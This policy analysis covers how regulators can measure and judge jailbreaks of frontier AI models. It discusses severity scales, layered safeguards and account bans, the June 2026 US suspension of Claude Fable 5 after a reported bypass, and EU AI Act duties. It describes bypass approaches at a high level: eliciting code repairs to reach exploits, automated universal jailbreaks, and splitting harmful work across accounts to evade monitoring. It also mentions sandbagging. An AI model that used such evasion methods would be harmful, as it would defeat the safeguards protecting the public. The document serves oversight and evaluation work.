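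The hours needed to find a jailbreak will also become harder to compare as testers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a team needed seven hours last year and one hour this year, the safeguards may have become weaker or the team's tools may have improved. The regulator can find out which by running the new tools on last year's system, if the developer has kept it.

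### Success rate and quality

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how to measure what a jailbreak achieves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocking the model | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocking the model | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as they first stood | 10.0% |
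| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that this jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused almost all of the fall to 10%. This is a good result for the safeguards but a fragile one, because anyone who found a better way past the blocks while keeping the rest of the technique could get close to 83%. The final zero applies only to this jailbreak. UK AISI found others that got the model through long tasks such as developing exploits and appeared to leave its abilities intact.

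UK AISI warns that its compliance figures don't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it, so the regulator needs the same quality checks here as for judging capability, though it uses the results differently. If the model complied with 90% of requests but gave useless answers, its refusals performed badly even though the attacker gained little. The regulator should report both facts, because the next jailbreak may get the same compliance with better answers.

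### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Even accurate help may add nothing to what an attacker could already get elsewhere. Anthropic made this comparison central to its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it outlined in June 2026, as the US government lifted restrictions on Fable 5 that had followed a reported jailbreak, and published in more detail in July. The scale has four axes:

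| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
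| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a band. The bands are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the band but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others.

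Capability gain is the only axis on which a score of zero ends the assessment. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score. If a technique produces a hundred supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the three real ones, the attacker still has to supply much of the expertise.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. It imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would score as severe because the capability gain would be large. If someone jailbroke a model into doing the same thing today, the score would be CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

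This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the safeguards worked. The safeguards let through the same kind of request in 2021 and today. A tester who tries a jailbreak on a well-known flaw will see no capability gain, even though the same jailbreak might also uncover flaws that no scanner detects. The regulator should try the jailbreak on harder tasks before concluding that there is no gain.

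Another reason to treat the scale with care is who wrote it. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to its most capable models for defensive work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, so all four companies have a commercial interest in how serious a jailbreak appears. Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism, which several of its features deserve.

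Existing tools include other companies' AI models. If assessors count what those models can do when jailbroken, one poorly protected competitor could push the capability-gain score for everyone else's jailbreaks towards zero, and FAR.AI's results suggest that such competitors exist. Each developer could then excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to another's. A regulator could limit this by scoring capability gain twice, once against all available tools and once without the jailbroken models.

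A regulator that keeps its own jailbreak confidential would give it a low score on the discoverability axis, although someone else might find the same weakness the next day. Because assessors add the scores, an easy, well-known jailbreak that offers a small gain could also outrank a difficult one that offers a large gain. The power to raise the band helps with both problems, but a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has little reason to use that power.

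Anthropic already uses similar language for its own releases. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If "critical" means CJS-4, the statement doesn't rule out a CJS-3 jailbreak, which the scale rates as high.

Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, testers first check how much a jailbreak unlocks of what OpenAI's policies prohibit. If it unlocks something, they measure how much of its ability the model keeps. They don't consider what public tools can do. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell today could therefore count against the safeguards under OpenAI's procedure while scoring zero on Anthropic's scale. OpenAI's procedure is better suited to judging the safeguards and Anthropic's scale to judging the danger, and a regulator that has found a bypass needs to judge both.

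### Judging the layers together

UK AISI sorts safeguard layers into system safeguards (such as refusals and classifiers), access safeguards (such as identity checks and bans) and maintenance safeguards (such as rewards for reporting jailbreaks), which keep the other two working over time. A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate normally rests on all three, so a regulator shouldn't judge it by the weakest one alone.

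Results for a single layer of safeguards can look alarming out of context. OpenAI tested its models on cyber prompts that an automated attacker had designed to beat earlier models, with the classifiers and other protections outside the model switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59.0% of the prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The 59.0% measures Sol's refusal training alone under deliberately harsh conditions, and customers never use Sol without the other layers.

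Multiplying the layers' failure rates can also understate how many harmful requests get past all of them. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% will get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% will if both miss the same requests. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely, but people who design jailbreaks look for inputs that get past every layer.

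The same problem arises over time. OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of a set of difficult cyber cases. If its misses were independent, it would miss all of three harmful exchanges less than 1% of the time. But a technique that evades the monitor once will probably evade it again. The regulator therefore has to run its bypass against the complete system for the whole length of the task.

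Regulators often can't do this, because their testers use accounts that the developer has agreed not to ban. When an ordinary account makes suspicious requests, OpenAI may add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or suspend it. For accounts it considers high-risk, it can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests. A tester with an exempt account faces the same model on every attempt, while a real attacker may get more refusals or lose access after repeated attempts.

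Suppose a tester sends 600 flagged requests before finding a working bypass. If the developer bans ordinary accounts after 30 flags, an attacker following the same path would need about 20 accounts, each of which might require an identity check. The bypass would be real, but the tester's hours would understate the effort an attacker would need to find it.

Account bans matter much less once someone has found a bypass. If using it raises no flags, an attacker may need only one account and may have copied the bypass from someone else. The regulator should measure how hard it is to find a bypass separately from how hard it is to use one. It can develop the bypass on an exempt account, then try it from a new, ordinary account without warning the developer's monitoring staff. It should record how much harmful help the model gives before the developer intervenes. If the account completes the task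 and is banned a day later, the monitoring may help catch the attacker but didn't prevent the harm.

Account bans have other weaknesses. OpenAI calls them a coarse tool because security professionals can trigger the same warnings as criminals. Many people also reach a model through another company's app, and unless that company tells OpenAI which user sent each request, OpenAI will struggle to single out an attacker. An attacker can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or ban the people who run them.

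### Detection and repair

Some jailbreaks will get through, so the strength of a developer's safeguards depends partly on how quickly it detects and fixes them. The regulator can record how long the developer takes to detect the bypass without help, and how long it takes to block the bypass after receiving a report. The regulator should then test the fix, because a developer can block one technique without removing the underlying weakness.

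GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 show why the last step matters. UK AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak UK AISI reported before launch. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, which suggests it thought OpenAI had blocked individual techniques more than it had fixed their common cause.

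A repair can also make the model less useful. After the report that led to the restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. In biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could stop every jailbreak by making the model refuse everything, so to test a repair fairly, the regulator should try the original technique, some variants the developer hasn't seen, and harmless requests.

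### Whether any jailbreak should block a release

A regulator could avoid most of these measurements by requiring that a model have no known jailbreak before release. The main objection is that no model could reliably meet that standard. If UK AISI can break every system it tests, the rule would stop every public release that UK AISI examined first, including models whose jailbreaks give attackers nothing new. The rule would also keep useful models from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that its models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on well-defended targets, and that broad access therefore did more good than harm. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, adds that defensive and offensive security require much of the same work, so it is hard to block one without blocking the other.

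The reply is that a developer can't use the limits of its safeguards to argue for release. If a model is unsafe without reliable safeguards, and nobody can make them reliable, the developer should not release it. The fact that every competitor has the same problem doesn't make any of the models safer.

Both arguments are sound within limits, and the choice between them depends on how much harm one successful bypass can do. If a catastrophe requires hundreds of assisted steps, safeguards that interrupt most attempts may reduce the risk enough, but even a rare failure is unacceptable if a single answer could cause one. OpenAI makes the first assumption about both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator should test that assumption as seriously as the safeguards, because the case for accepting imperfect safeguards depends on it.

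Defenders of release can also argue that withholding a model achieves little, but only if attackers can use a close substitute. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has the same weights, so a universal jailbreak of it would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

A developer can also choose something between full release and none, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Mythos 5, and a strict no-jailbreak rule for public models could still allow that. UK AISI makes a more modest case for imperfect safeguards on widely used models. These safeguards can delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, giving defenders time to prepare. This supports a release only if the delay is long enough and defenders use it.

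A workable rule would probably set a level of resistance that some models meet and others don't, but the result would depend heavily on how resistance is measured. If the rule prohibited universal jailbreaks that experts with inside access could find within a day, GPT-5.6 would have failed during its pre-release testing. If it prohibited those that FAR.AI's toolkit could find for under $10,000, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed and Grok 4.5 would have failed. A regulator that chose between these rules after seeing the results could pass or fail GPT-5.6 as it liked, so it has to choose before the test begins.

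## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market after hearing that testers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. This was apparently the first time the government had done this to a commercial AI product (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government and Anthropic had not agreed beforehand what a bypass would prove, and they spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating.

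### From release to return

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

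Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

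At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night. Lutnick seems to have intended this. He answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him by phone that Anthropic could no longer keep the model available, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the commentator Zvi.

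Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5. On June 26 Lutnick dropped its license requirement for a list of approved organizations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### What the bypass produced

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic chose her to review the report, but she told The Atlantic in an interview quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic wasn't paying her. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

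According to Moussouris in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers then got it to produce repairs. In several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts for testing those repairs. This could help an attacker as well as a defender because, as Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

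Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. This gives the model more credit than Moussouris's account does. If the researchers did much of the work turning repairs into working scripts, the result partly measures their own skill, and only the transcripts could show how much.

Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could.

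### What Anthropic had already declared

Like UK AISI's jailbreak, Amazon's bypass could not show that Anthropic had missed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The scores Anthropic published on release day showed far greater ability than anything in the public descriptions of Amazon's report.

Anthropic made one claim about what Mythos 5 could not do in cyberattacks when it placed the model in Tier 1, the lower of two risk tiers in its compliance framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive techniques as it goes. To contradict the Tier 1 placement, Amazon's researchers would have needed to get something like an independent, adaptive attack out of Fable 5. They got repairs and one exploit demonstration,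 with people doing some of the steps.

The safeguard claim was easier to challenge. Anthropic had argued that Fable 5 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because its classifiers consistently catch cyber requests and Opus 4.8 then answers them. In one test of exploit-building, the classifiers had flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Amazon's technique disproved the first part of this argument, since Fable 5 itself answered requests that it should have handed over. But the conclusion still held, because Anthropic later compared the models and found that the older Opus 4.8 could do the same tasks. Users who got past the safeguards had therefore gained nothing they couldn't already get from Opus 4.8.

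It is harder to say whether the safeguards failed at their main purpose. Anthropic called the behavior a borderline case, inside its safety margin of probably harmless requests. That description fits the vulnerability findings fairly well but the exploit demonstration less well, because the list Anthropic published in July puts exploit development among the things the company means to block. A short script that confirms a repair works can look much like an exploit, so the demonstration may have been as routine as Anthropic says. But Anthropic made this judgment after the bypass, when it had a strong interest in calling the result minor.

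The system card, which predates the dispute, gives Anthropic's account some support. It said the blocks would also cover activities useful to both attackers and defenders, and it recommended Opus 4.8 for that work, through a program for verified customers. Anthropic was therefore already willing to let some customers do such tasks with another model.

### Whether the comparison was hard enough

Anthropic's comparison answers the question of what Amazon's researchers gained on the tasks they tried. It says much less about what the technique might have unlocked on harder ones, because the tasks may have been too easy to tell the models apart. Anthropic's own scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest this:

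| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw without hints and gain some control over what the program writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Firefox | Turn a known crash into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 score about 6 points apart on known flaws and about 80 points apart on full exploits. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, so even if their technique had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities, the results might have looked much like those of Opus 4.8.

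Zvi proposed an experiment that would have avoided this problem. Testers would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos 5 could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better, the technique gave no uplift worth worrying about. Zvi expected that result, because an attacker who must work backwards from a repair and then build the exploit alone gets little from the stronger model.

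A regulator would want to add Mythos 5 to this experiment. Its score would show how much ability the safeguards blocked, and so how much of that ability the technique had unlocked. The government was well placed to ask for this test, because Anthropic already had a version with the cyber safeguards lifted and partners who were using it to find flaws.

### What security experts said

Moussouris concluded that the bypass was not really a bypass, because the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work that any useful coding model has to be able to do. Zvi noted in mid-June that he had seen nobody claim she was lying or mistaken about the report's contents. Kahn writes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, which is chaining several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

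About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The evidence for the letter's two arguments is uneven. The first was that other models could do the kind of code review that Amazon had obtained, which agrees with Anthropic's tests. The second was that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports.

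The published scores don't support the second argument. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points out of 16 on the exploit-building test in which Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every attempt, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI also judged Mythos 5 better at attacking small, weakly protected company networks than any other publicly available model it had tested. The signatories knew their field, but Moussouris said her colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report, so the letter is weak evidence about what the report showed.

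### The case for acting

In response to the point that weaker models could do the same tasks, an official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, the Amazon result mattered because of what the model could do without its safeguards, regardless of what the researchers got it to do. Sacks similarly argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. Zvi, who rejects the argument in this case, compares it to saying that keepers should worry when a bear gets out of its cage, even if it eats only two flowers.

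This argument is reasonable if the technique really did get past the safeguards. A narrow bypass can point to a broader one, and there was evidence of broader ones. Within days, UK AISI's testers had sometimes got Fable 5 through several steps of an attack. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, worked on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. It found a strategy that got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt that strategy to the safeguards as launched. The same strategy might have been more dangerous on Fable 5, whose underlying model is much better at that task.

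The safeguards did well in other tests. In a public contest against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. A private contest against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. But Anthropic acknowledges that contestants couldn't automate attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, and a determined attacker would do both.

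All of these results, good and bad, were in the system card on June 9. The UK AISI finding was in some ways more worrying than Amazon's, because it included steps of actual attacks. If the government could accept the UK AISI finding on Tuesday, it needed a reason to find Amazon's intolerable on Friday. Possibly the reason was that Amazon's method was easier to use. UK AISI's testers were specialists, while Moussouris described Amazon's method as very simple, and a weakness that anyone can use may deserve a faster response than one that takes experts days to exploit. Amazon may also have told officials things that have not become public.

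The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the Fable bypass. Such access would be a problem of account security and vetting, and a test of Fable 5's refusals could not show whether it had happened.

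The administration also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Even Zvi, who thinks there was no real jailbreak, thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case, though mainly for political reasons. A pause of a few days would also have helped technically, by allowing time for the harder comparison.

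However, the government's remedy did not match the evidence. If Amazon had shown that the underlying model was more dangerous than Anthropic believed, withdrawing both versions would have made sense, since they use the same weights. Evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were weak was no new reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released with fewer safeguards to partners it had vetted. The order withdrew Mythos 5 anyway and stopped the defensive work those partners were doing.

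### The repair and CAISI's view

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the underlying model can still find the same flaws, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, since the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

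The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for variants of it or for an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic says the model's output in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which an outside tester could also check.

Anthropic writes that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes the remark to Anthropic. Anthropic gives no figures, so it is unclear whether CAISI measured the hours needed to find a bypass, the share of attacks that succeeded or the quality of the resulting output. If Anthropic relays the view correctly, the department's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

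Senior officials at the department have themselves spoken in more general terms. On lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the June order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, S&P Global (2026) reports.

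By September Anthropic had loosened its restrictions. The system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, says that Anthropic will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get. This makes it more plausible that the June result fell within the safety margin. It also means that a test that counted as a bypass in June might count as normal use a few months later.

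### The legal basis

Lutnick gave no reasons for the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not accuse the company of testing its model badly, misreporting its abilities or failing to protect it. He cited export-control law on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreigners access without a license. Under that law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so an export rule could shut down a domestic service.

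*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter that four members of Congress sent Lutnick on June 18, describes the order as an "is informed" notice, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license. The members asked which evaluations the decision was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what justified the finding of a military-intelligence risk.

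Zvi doubted that the rule applied that broadly. He read it as covering items meant for military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. He also argued that selling access might not be an export, because customers receive a model's answers, not the model itself. He guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached these questions, but thought it would be hard to get that far. Kessler told the committee that such notices don't necessarily need the review by other departments that license applications go through.

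Export law also explains the terms on which the models came back. The department withdrew the restrictions based on its evaluation of "diversion risks", a phrase that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes. In export control, diversion means that goods end up with someone who shouldn't have them. An official applying that test asks who might get the model, and doesn't have to decide whether the developer estimated its capability correctly or kept its promises about safeguards.

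President Trump had addressed testing in a separate instrument, the executive order Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, which he signed on June 2, a week before the release. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. It also called for a formal process for assessing models' cyber capabilities and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. According to Zvi, the testing process was not due to start until July 31, so Anthropic could not have gone through it in early June. Skipping it would not have been a breach anyway, since the framework was voluntary.

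The June 30 letter went further than the order in that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the text Alberto quotes in *Fable is Back*. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

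In July, Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now know that his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in the June 2 order. One person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the result was effectively licensing.

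## Which duty was breached under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can fine a developer only for specific failings, so after a jailbreak it has to work out which duty, if any, the developer broke. The US government, by contrast, did not accuse Anthropic of breaching any duty to test or protect Fable 5 when it took the model off the market.

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It classifies them as models "with systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

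Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the two duties that matter most after a bypass. Paragraph 1(a) requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting "adversarial testing", or deliberately attacking the model, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Paragraph 1(b) requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.

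Adversarial testing therefore belongs to the testing duty in 1(a), while 1(b) contains a separate duty to mitigate. A bypass can point to three different failures:

1. The developer tested the model's capability badly, which concerns 1(a).
2. The developer tested its safeguards badly, which also concerns 1(a).
3. The safeguards were too weak for the risk, which concerns 1(b).

A developer that thoroughly attacks its own safeguards, records that they fail and releases the model anyway would have sound testing but inadequate mitigation. Another developer might have strong safeguards that it barely tested. Paragraph 1(b) also covers assessment, so a developer that badly underestimates its model may breach both paragraphs.

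Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. A jailbreak in a controlled test will rarely involve either duty. It gets harmful answers out of a model but doesn't give the attacker the weights.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how hard testers have to try or how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation, is much more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk.

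Signing the Code is voluntary, so if a signatory tests a model badly, the legal breach is of Article 55, and the Code helps to show what that article required. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Article 55 grants a presumption of compliance only to developers that follow a European harmonised standard (a technical standard that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request), though Martino Lena describes signing the Code as a way to create that presumption. Until the EU publishes such a standard, developers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

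| Possible failure | Duty in Article 55 | Main provisions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability badly tested | 1(a), and the assessment part of 1(b) | Appendices 3.2 and 3.4 |
| Safeguards badly tested | 1(a) | Appendix 3.3 |
| Safeguards too weak | The mitigation part of 1(b) | Measure 5.1 |

The Code's legal notes on identifying and analyzing risks cite Article 55(1) as a whole, so this division between 1(a) and 1(b) is an interpretation.

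Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to reduce the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage and the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. The minimum therefore depends on the developer's own misuse scenarios. If one of them involves a criminal group that can fine-tune the model, a test that uses only prompts doesn't meet the minimum. If they all involve novices with an ordinary account, a regulator that raises the score through months of fine-tuning hasn't shown that the developer missed it.

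The developer would still have to meet the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers themselves accept as working best. A developer that signed the Code therefore can't defend a weak capability test by pointing out that its competitors test the same way.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code addresses refusals that hide a capability. Test teams need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They also need enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower the capability estimate, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. A developer that scored refusals as failures would have trouble showing that it had met these requirements.

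According to Martino Lena, OpenAI did the opposite for GPT-6 Astra and counted refusals as successes in tests of what the model can do. In the earlier example, where the model solved 30 tasks, refused 45 and failed 25, this rule would give a score of 75 instead of 30. The rule may overstate what the model can do, but no ability goes uncounted because the model refused. Lena objects that OpenAI was choosing which kind of error to prefer, and that nothing obliged it to present this as a choice.

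Under Appendix 3.3, the more a developer's case for release relies on safeguards, the more it has to test them. A developer that makes an inability claim has to do fairly little safeguard testing, but one that makes a safeguard claim has to test in depth, including with jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. It has to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

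Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases the model. This is hardest to achieve when the weights are published, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

The word "sufficiently" has no fixed measure, such as a number of expert hours. Under the Code, mitigations must keep the risk acceptable, and developers write their own criteria for what is acceptable. They must justify those criteria, but Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves them a lot of room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. To show that safeguards were too weak, the Commission may therefore also have to argue that the developer's criteria were too lax.

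Measure 4.1 limits this freedom somewhat. For the main risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, signatories have to define measurable tiers based on capability, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They also have to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for people getting around the safeguards, so a signatory can't argue that it had no reason to plan for either. Suppose the next tier begins at 50 tasks out of 100 and the developer declared 30. If a re-test finds 45, the margin was large enough and the decision to release the model may still have been right, but if it finds 62, the margin was too small.

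### What the Commission should already have on file

Developers that signed the Code must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, though the office can allow a short delay. Under Measure 7.3, the report must compare the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when fully elicited. The office should therefore have the developer's account of how much the safeguards reduce the danger before it re-tests the model.

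The report must also explain how the developer scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each one. These samples offer a quick way to look for hidden refusals. If the model refused 45 of 100 tasks, five random samples would include at least one refusal about 95% of the time. The office can then ask for a larger set.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release no longer holds. Such grounds include better evaluation methods and other signs that the assessment was materially inaccurate. The developer also has to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case. If it wrote that its argument depends on specialists needing weeks to find a universal jailbreak, and the regulator's testers find one in an afternoon, it must update the report.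 A developer that ignores the finding may breach Article 55 from then on, even if its original testing was excellent.

### Developers that did not sign

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The others have to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2), and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate.

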